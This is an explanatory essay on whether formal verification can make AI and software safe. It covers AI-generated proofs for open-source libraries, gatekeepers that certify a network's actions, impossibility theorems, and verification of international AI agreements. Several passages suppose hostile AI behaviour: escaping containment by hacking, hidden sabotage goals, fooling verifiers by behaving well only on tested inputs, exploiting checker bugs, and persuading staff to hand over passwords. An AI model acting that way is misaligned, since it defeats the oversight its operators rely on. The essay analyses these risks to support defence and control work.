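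Models have improved a lot since then. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a formal-methods specialist at the software company Galois found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole job. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had reported that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together on the same task since 2024. Few useful programs, though, have a specification as short as Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and whose meaning nobody disputes.

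### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied the approach to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes.

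OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs for these libraries, and the two companies turned the tests into specifications. A test might pass a file of random bytes to an image library and then exit. The corresponding specification requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests and that the work took a few weeks.

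The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are 900 times as long in total as the original seL4 proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but this isn't necessary because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

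Claude sometimes had to repair a program before proving anything about it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Attackers often use such errors to take over a computer.

Far more software has been verified than in the seL4 project, but the property proved is much weaker. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does. A no-crash proof for an XML reader would still hold if the reader returned an empty document for every file, unless the test itself checked the contents. A no-crash proof for a login program would still hold if the program accepted an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and explains that they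 rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a similar project with the research organisation RAND, covering about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up secure connections for WireGuard, a widely used privacy tool. The project will attempt to prove that the code is free of memory errors and follows WireGuard's specification. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

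The library proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on other kinds of chip. Claude failed some of the tests, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those tests so that others can try them.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports progress on x86, the family of chips in most servers. These chips are much harder to reason about than RISC-V chips. A standard routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps in its RISC-V version, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify. The team began in mid-September 2026 and used leading AI models under expert guidance. By the end of October, it had proved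 a security property of one complete x86 program, from launch to exit.

That proof assumes a specific processor, an operating system that always provides the memory the program requests, and no interference from outside the program. It also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program reaches its own code. A company could probably meet most of these conditions, but it would have to check them on each machine.

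### Bugs that a proof can miss

When AI writes the proofs, people have more reason to check what the proofs are about. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model translate some of Anthropic's software into formal languages such as Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise can prove the code correct. A proof about a translation applies to the original program only if the translation is faithful. For example, if the translation combines two steps into one, the proof will miss any error that occurs when another program acts between those steps.

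Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem in the library project by proving properties of the compiled program itself, which also means nobody has to trust the compiler. They still had to describe the chip and the operating system, and a mistake in that description could make the proofs worthless on a real machine.

A specification can be too weak even when it looks complete. The blog kirancodes discusses lean-zip, a compression library with a Lean proof that, for any data x shorter than one gigabyte,

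decompress(compress(x)) = x

The theorem guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it loses no data. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't show that the files get any smaller. It also doesn't apply to a damaged file, or to one that an attacker has designed to crash the decompressor.

Large proofs often depend on many such assumptions, which users may not know about. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification relies without proof on Lean's own checker, a translation of the official RISC-V specification, the consistency of memory, certain lookup tables, and the mechanism that joins statements about different parts of the system. If any of these is wrong, SP1 could fail even though every proof is valid.

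The checker may have flaws as well. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who built a verified checker for the core of Coq, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in the original checker. Such bugs rarely affect honest users, who would have to hit them by accident. A model is more likely to find one if it makes millions of attempts and developers reward it whenever the checker accepts a proof. Checking each proof with a second, independently written checker would make this kind of failure much less likely.

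In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that coordinate several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols themselves, but the bugs elsewhere could still crash servers or give users wrong answers. Three research systems are too few to estimate how common such bugs are, but the study suggests that testers should concentrate on the interfaces between verified code and everything else.

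In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but that he still doesn't feel confident in a system just because it has been verified. He points out that people mean many things by "formally verified". A buyer would learn more by asking which property the developers proved, for which version of the program, and on what assumptions.

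### Did AI arrive too late?

Dickson's fourth objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) was that AI would not help formal methods much until it was too late. He accepted that AI would probably make proofs easier to find, but he thought the greatest difficulties came before the proof, in modelling the world and specifying what is safe. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and the other sciences involved, so he doubted that even a very large number of AI systems with expert ability would transform the work soon. He concluded that major help against serious AI threats would come with superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro replied that both the need for formal methods and the technology behind them might soon change rapidly.

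Omohundro was right about software. Within about two years of Dickson's essay, AI was producing proofs about widely used libraries in weeks. These proofs address a serious threat, because AI systems can now easily find and exploit software flaws. Dickson also underestimated what extra expert labour could do. Thousands of AI agents can work on a proof at once, without anyone reading the results, once a checker can judge each attempt automatically.

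His doubts about modelling the physical world have held up better. Anthropic and Theorem could model a RISC-V chip because its designers build it to follow a published specification. No such specification exists for a virus or a human body, so scientists have to work out the rules from experiments, and an AI that is good at finding proofs doesn't supply the missing measurements. The library project does not noticeably advance Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine, which depends on a proof that a design is safe for humans.

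The evidence on specifications is mixed. ScienceToStartup, a site that rates research for its commercial potential, summarises a test in which Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems. An automatic method that compares specifications with reference versions accepted 81.3%. This strong result goes against Dickson's expectation that AI would help mainly with proofs. But somebody had already described each problem and written a reference specification for it. People who disagree about how many homes a power-grid controller may disconnect have no such reference.

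Dickson had also recommended that developers keep verifying code, partly because AI might soon run power and water treatment plants. The new results undermine his forecast about timing but are consistent with his view that verification works best on the software inside a machine.

### Safer software and hostile AI

Suppose a hostile AI system is trying to break into a water company that has 100 programs exposed to the internet. Each program has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that the system can exploit. (These figures are invented.) The chance that at least one program has such a flaw is about 87%. If the company replaces half the programs with versions that have been proved free of such flaws, the chance falls only to 64%. If it replaces 90 of them, the chance is 18%.

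A company that verifies only a few of its programs therefore gains little, and few companies could afford to verify them all separately. Verifying shared libraries is more manageable, because one proof can protect every program that uses the library. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, with definite plans for getting the results adopted. For larger codebases, it recommends other protections that organisations can apply sooner.

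Proofs could also help contain an AI system on the computers that run it. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. If the software that separates an AI system from the internet has no exploitable flaws, the system can't escape by hacking that software. This protection works whatever the system's goals are, even if its developers don't understand how it thinks.

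But an AI system could cause harm without hacking anything. If the water company has put it in charge of the pumps, it already has permission to run them, and verified software will carry out its orders even if they are harmful. It might also persuade an employee to give it a password. Proofs about the surrounding software can't show that the system won't try either of these things, so developers would need to prove something about the neural network itself.

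## What can be proved about neural networks and general agents?

To rule out harmful orders from an AI system, developers need a proof about the orders, or about the neural network that produces them.

### From ad hoc tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, according to how strong an assurance each kind provides.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
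| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests the developers think of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Uses the system's answers to generate harder tests |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose tests |
| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would cover all of them if it ran for ever |
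| 7 | Does the same, but searches first where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has not yet covered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, or proves that it is zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The evaluations and red-teaming that AI developers rely on are at the lower levels. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs. A level 8 tool that has covered 990,000 of them can report that 10,000 remain, but any of those might cause a disaster. A level 9 tool has to account for all million. The short proof at level 10 adds little assurance, because a small checker can confirm a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. But a short proof helps people see which assumptions the result depends on.

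### A proof that ignores the network

Developers can prove properties of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. They can also prove properties of the network and its surroundings together, for example that a water tank never overflows. Or they can prove that each action the network proposes is safe before the action takes effect, without analyzing the network itself.

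Suppose a neural network controls a pump that keeps the water in a tank near a target height. (The example is invented.) Let x be the water's height above the target in metres, so a negative x means that the water is too low. Without the pump, a fifth of the gap closes each minute. The pump can add or remove up to 0.1 metres, so the new height is

x′ = 0.8x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.1

The tank overflows if x goes above 1 and runs dry if x goes below −1. If x starts between these limits, 0.8x is at most 0.8 in size, so x′ is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 in size. The water is therefore still within the limits a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that, so the tank never overflows or runs dry. The range from −1 to 1 serves as the certificate, and a checker only has to confirm one line of arithmetic.

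This proof holds for any network, even one with a trillion weights and a hidden goal of flooding the building, as long as something limits u to 0.1. Either a small pump or a gatekeeper that rejects larger values would do this.

The gatekeeper could also be more permissive and allow any u that keeps 0.8x + u between −1 and 1. The network could then move the water by up to a metre in either direction when it is at its target height, but could add at most 0.2 metres when x is 1. The gatekeeper can always safely replace a bad proposal by switching the pump off, because that keeps x′ between −0.8 and 0.8.

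This is why Dalrymple and colleagues can treat the AI system as a black box. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Similarly, a model of the tank may be much simpler than the network that controls the pump.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar filter for any AI system that is certain to finish its calculation. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a safe default. In one example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces any number below 0 or above 1 into the range from 0 to 1. The result is always a valid probability, but it may still be inaccurate. Melo and colleagues accept that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

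### Certificates that a network learns

A single range works for the tank because one number describes its state. For a moving vehicle, whether a position is safe also depends on speed, so the safe region has a more complicated shape. With more variables, people may not be able to find the safe region by hand.

Developers can instead train a second network to find a certificate. This network gives every state a score, like the danger score in the power-grid example, and a verifier searches for states in which the score breaks the required conditions. Developers add any such states to the training data and train the network again. Once the verifier has proved that no such states remain, the certificate is valid within the model, regardless of how the training went.

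A related certificate, called a Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles near its target. Its score must fall at every step until the system is close. For the tank, the score can be |x|. After a minute, the score is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.5. The water therefore ends up within about half a metre of the target.

Researchers still verify learned certificates only for small systems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two sets of such problems. One uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems described by two to six numbers. The other concerns the stability of neural controllers and uses a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The space a verifier has to cover grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input into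 100 intervals gives 10,000 regions for two inputs and a trillion for six.

### How a verifier examines a network

The same competition shows what tools can prove about networks directly. Many of its networks consist of units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, a tiny network with two such units might calculate

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

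Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1, and the second's is between 0 and 0.5. If the verifier considers them separately, it can conclude only that y is between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't rule out negative values. It can complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is below 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so y equals x. When x is 0.5 or more, both units are active and y is 0.5. y is not negative in either case.

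Leading tools combine fast estimates with this kind of splitting. If the estimate for one part is good enough, the tool can skip further splits within it. In the worst case it can't skip any, and must check up to 2^300 cases for a network with 300 units, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The problems in the 2026 competition cover a wide range of sizes.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
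|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying images from the CIFAR-100 collection | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying images with the VGG-16 network | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

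The property usually checked in image networks is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture, within a stated limit, changes the network's answer. A proof of this covers infinitely many altered versions of that picture, but a different photograph needs its own proof.

The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of just over two minutes. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was a poor strategy. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the field grew to 11 teams with 13 tools a year later. The verifier that came second in 2026, Vibecheck, was built in two months by two researchers at Stony Brook University using Claude Code, which shows that AI can help build verifiers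 as well as find proofs.

These results provide weaker evidence than a proof certificate would. If a tool reports a violation, it must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They don't require a proof when a tool reports that a property holds, and they accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Anyone relying on that answer therefore has to trust a large and complicated verifier.

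### Are the weights intractable?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He argues that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully.

The competition supports his point about size, since a language model with three billion parameters is about 22 times as large as the VGG-16 network and about 40,000 times as large as the small image transformers. The properties to prove are also harder to state for a language model. It is easy to specify that a label should stay the same when a few pixels change, but nobody has a formula for "never helps a user deceive someone" that a tool could check against the weights.

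He also objects that many proofs treat a computer's numbers as exact, although computers round them. In the usual 64-bit format, for instance, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A proof about exact numbers may therefore fail on a real machine. He goes too far when he concludes that such proofs are "completely irrelevant". PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can allow for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof about the tank also leaves a margin of 0.1 metres, far larger than any rounding error.

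Borderline cases remain hard to judge. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting a counterexample as a refutation if it broke the property only when they allowed a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some results could still depend on exactly how a computer runs the network.

Complexity theory gives another reason for pessimism. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A fast method that worked on every such network would therefore also provide fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, including 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

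Until recently, many researchers also accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This removes one reason to expect verifying networks to take exponential time, but it doesn't make verification fast. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps for a puzzle with n variables would not be exponential. It would need only 1,024 steps for 100 variables, but for a billion variables the number of steps would have more than 9,000 digits.

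NP-completeness also describes the worst case, and developers can choose networks that are easier to verify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) overlooks this when it argues that no AI system can be safe enough for safety-critical use. It claims that checking safety is coNP-complete, which is the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no bad input exists, and that safe policies make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. But developers don't pick policies at random, so the rarity of safe policies doesn't show that developers can't find one, just as people can write sentences even though almost every random string of letters is nonsense.

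### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

Verification might take much less work if people understood how a network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an explanation can shorten a proof.

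Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 parameters, and chose correctly about 99.9% of the time. They found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

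The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible input lists. Gross and colleagues compared this method with 101 others, most of which rely more heavily on the explanation of how the network works.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
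| Also simplify how the parts of the network interact | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method works because if one of these networks is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also be right about the full list. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10^36 lists to try.

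The shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees, though. The networks' true error rate is about 0.08%, but the middle method can only prove that it is below 4.7%. Some of the shortest proofs establish almost no accuracy.

This happens because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will typically add up to about 10, but a proof without information about how they combine must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, such errors grew so quickly that the result was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out in practice. If they are right, proofs about larger networks with many layers will be much harder.

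Later work has extended the idea, but not to anything like a leading model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people may be able to interpret. The paper also identifies an error that arises when several features affect the same neuron. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but tests its certificates on the first layer of a much smaller model, BERT-tiny.

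In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) present an algorithm that can prove that a particular piece of text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that nothing a user adds afterwards, up to a certain length, changes its output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. The proof covers every possible addition up to that length, so proofs about trained weights needn't be limited to tiny changes in one input.

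Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about today's large models, but his objection applies mainly to proofs about the weights. It is much weaker against a gatekeeper that checks actions, because the proof about the tank holds for a network of any size.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics make a more general objection, based on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about what a program does, rather than how its code is written. Unless the answer to such a question is the same for every program, no single procedure can always answer it correctly in finite time.

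Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates this with a gatekeeper that must block exactly the programs that would ever open a safe. A program that runs a calculation and then opens the safe is harmless only if the calculation never ends. A perfect gatekeeper could therefore determine whether any given calculation will end, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

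One version of this program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Proving the program harmless would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so we can still prove that a particular program is safe. The proof about Abs covers every whole number, and the proof about the tank covers every moment in the future.

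### How the impossibility results define their terms

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

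The proof uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately. An accurate system can't answer that the program stops, because the answer would then be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this.

The proof is valid, but its definition of human-level reasoning is extremely demanding. A system could outperform every scientist and still fail to meet it because of one puzzle built around the system's own code. This failure would also be harmless in a gatekeeper, which would only decline to certify an unusual program with no practical use. Panigrahy and Sharan say that systems might combine all three qualities under looser definitions.

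*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes more broadly that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate. It defines a general system as one that can carry out any computation and change its own code without restriction. No algorithm can then determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change.

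Much of this conclusion comes from the definition. A system that can do any office job but cannot rewrite itself would be general in the ordinary sense, and this result wouldn't apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check a single finite system at one moment, though this may take far too much work in practice. He objects that checking the current system doesn't help with all the systems it might turn into. But its owners don't need to certify all of those in advance, because they could refuse each change until it comes with a proof.

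He also proves that a system can always deceive a verifier that looks at its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests. He extends it to every verifier that finishes in a finite time, on the grounds that none can examine infinitely many cases. But a verifier that reads the code can cover infinitely many cases with a short argument, as the proof about Abs does.

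Pérez-Acle draws the more careful conclusion that every reliable rulebook rejects at least one safe program. A reliable rulebook never approves an unsafe program and backs every approval with evidence that a machine can check. For any such rulebook, he constructs a program that opens the safe if the rulebook approves it and otherwise does nothing. The rulebook can't approve this program, so the program never acts and is therefore safe. The program needn't be much longer than the rulebook itself.

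Limiting how long programs may run doesn't remove the difficulty. If the limit is an hour, a gatekeeper can check each program by running it in isolation for that long. But if the gatekeeper used a much faster method, a program could run that method on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend about an hour on some programs, which is no faster than running them.

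Ordinary programs caused far less trouble in his simulations. Of the 2.2 million programs he generated at random, 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. A hostile AI system could still defeat a short test by waiting longer. But the programs that no reliable rulebook can approve are ones someone has designed around the rulebook, and a gatekeeper loses little by refusing them.

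### Building systems that are easy to prove safe

Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work without judging every program correctly, as long as there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and no program it must refuse. Linux works this way when it runs small extensions in its kernel. Its built-in verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe, and programmers rewrite the others until they pass. Proof-carrying code follows the same principle.

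Melo and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. The parts must also keep those properties when combined. For example, an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes information through a fixed number of layers, always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite chain of such networks.

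A reliable gatekeeper also refuses some harmless programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in one simple language, Pérez-Acle's methods proved or refuted the safety of 98.2%. In another test, he used small models of a program's possible states and a very crude rule that allowed a model only if it contained no forbidden operation. The rule allowed 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. Better rules would allow more, but the drop suggests that simple restrictions reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow.

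The wording of a rule can make compliance easier to certify. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program can meet by visibly doing something, such as recording its plan before it changes any data. Observers can confirm compliance as soon as the program has done this. A rule such as "Never reveal a secret" is much harder to certify because the program could still break it later, however well it has behaved so far.

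The loss of ability also depends on how much of the system the restriction covers. Hatfield-Dodds expects that ordinary software will never match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so rewriting a whole network as provable code could lose much of its ability. A gatekeeper leaves the network unchanged and blocks only the actions it can't approve. That may be almost none of the actions for a pump, but it could be nearly all of them for a chatbot, because harmful advice is so hard to specify.

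Requiring a proof for every change could also slow down systems that improve themselves. A new version that is better and perfectly safe may have to wait for months while AI systems look for a proof. A developer that requires these proofs could fall behind a rival that doesn't.

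## Would companies and states require proofs of safety?

A developer has less to fear from waiting for a proof if its rivals have to wait too. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a rule that applies to every developer. Once a system's risks or abilities pass some threshold, its developer would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that the system is safe.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. Suppose that after months of testing, experts can say only that a system's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The system goes on sale if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but if the developer has to prove that it is safe, it stays off the market even if the true risk is one in a million.

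Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees based on a world model to become increasingly important from AI Safety Level 3 up. The level comes from a scale that Anthropic published in 2023 and loosely based on American rules for biological laboratories. It covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on their own. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 precautions because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The company relied on tests, and no law required anything stronger.

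### Sharing the cost of verification

Companies have a reason to skip expensive safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues think verification could become cheap once somebody has paid for the specifications and tools, whereas a developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new system.

Suppose expert testing costs £10m per system, while verification costs £200m to develop and then £2m per system. (These figures are invented.) Verification becomes cheaper overall after 25 systems. A company that releases five systems a year would take five years to reach that number, but ten such companies sharing their tools would take six months.

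Somebody still has to pay the £200m, and each company would rather the others did, which is a good argument for public funding of the kind ARIA provides. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, because developers can rerun automated tests on a new system at little cost, and only the human experts have to start again. The £2m figure also assumes that the old world model suits the new system. It probably does for another pump controller, but a more capable assistant may affect parts of the world that the old model leaves out.

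Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that verified sensors, remote off switches and limits on where a device can operate may be feasible even if their most ambitious plans fail. A water company, for example, could buy any of these without waiting for a law or a treaty.

### What a certificate can show an inspector

Suppose two rival countries agree to run large AI systems only behind a gatekeeper program that blocks every connection to the other's power grid. One country sends the other its gatekeeper with a proof certificate, and the other country's inspectors check the certificate with software they wrote themselves. If the description of the computers and network is right, the inspectors now know, without trusting whoever wrote the gatekeeper, that it never opens such a connection.

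They still need to know several other things before they can rely on the treaty.

| What the inspectors need to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the program obey the rule, given the model? | The certificate |
| Do the declared computers run this program? | Signed statements from the chips, and inspection of the factories that make them |
| Does the network match its description? | Visits to the data centre |
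| Does the country have other computers? | Records of chip sales, intelligence and whistleblowers |

Dalrymple and colleagues compare certificates with the checks that helped states agree on nuclear treaties. Such checks can fail when inspectors see only what a country declares. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing amiss, while Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered this only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples there. A certificate resembles the earlier checks because it covers only the program that a country chooses to present.

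AI is also harder to inspect than uranium. Removing uranium from a store leaves a measurable shortfall, but somebody can copy an AI model onto a secret computer without anything going missing from the original data centre. Inspectors therefore have to keep track of the computers.

Advanced chips are easier to track than software. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. If a treaty limits only training, inspectors also don't need to find every small site. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden site could break a treaty that limits what countries do with AI.

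Better methods also weaken any limit on computation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, in five years a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations what takes 10^27 now. The treaty would need a procedure for lowering its limit, and the members would have to keep agreeing to lower it.

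In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit works out parts of such an inspection in more detail. He proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether they get the same snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, since a developer could use a secret stock to train models without inspection.

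*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method independently missed half of all violations, only one in 64 would escape all six. But a secret site full of untracked chips would escape all three technical methods, and under the same assumption the three that rely on people would miss one such site in eight. Baker and colleagues add that many of the devices still have to be built and tested against determined attackers.

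None of these methods needs a proof that an AI system is safe. They could support an agreement about how much computation countries use or which tests they run. Certificates would help with agreements about what a program may do, but only after the countries solved the problem of hidden computers.

### A licence that depends on a guarantee

Aguirre offers one of the most detailed proposals for linking permission to guarantees. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. He hopes AI will make it possible to prove important properties of large programs, such as that a person can always shut them down.

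His plan sorts AI systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, strong generality if it can do many kinds of task, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Systems with more of these properties face stricter requirements. Several levels of requirements include a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

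| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit and meets further requirements, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
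| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The power-grid controller from earlier sections would be in tier 2, because it works alone and matches experts but does only one job. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as strong only in generality, which puts it in tier 1. Today's leading models can work as agents on long tasks and match experts in many fields, so they would probably be in tier 3. Nobody can yet provide a convincing guarantee for such a system, so for now tier 3 would work much like a ban. That is consistent with Aguirre's view that nobody should build artificial general intelligence until it is provably safe or close to it.

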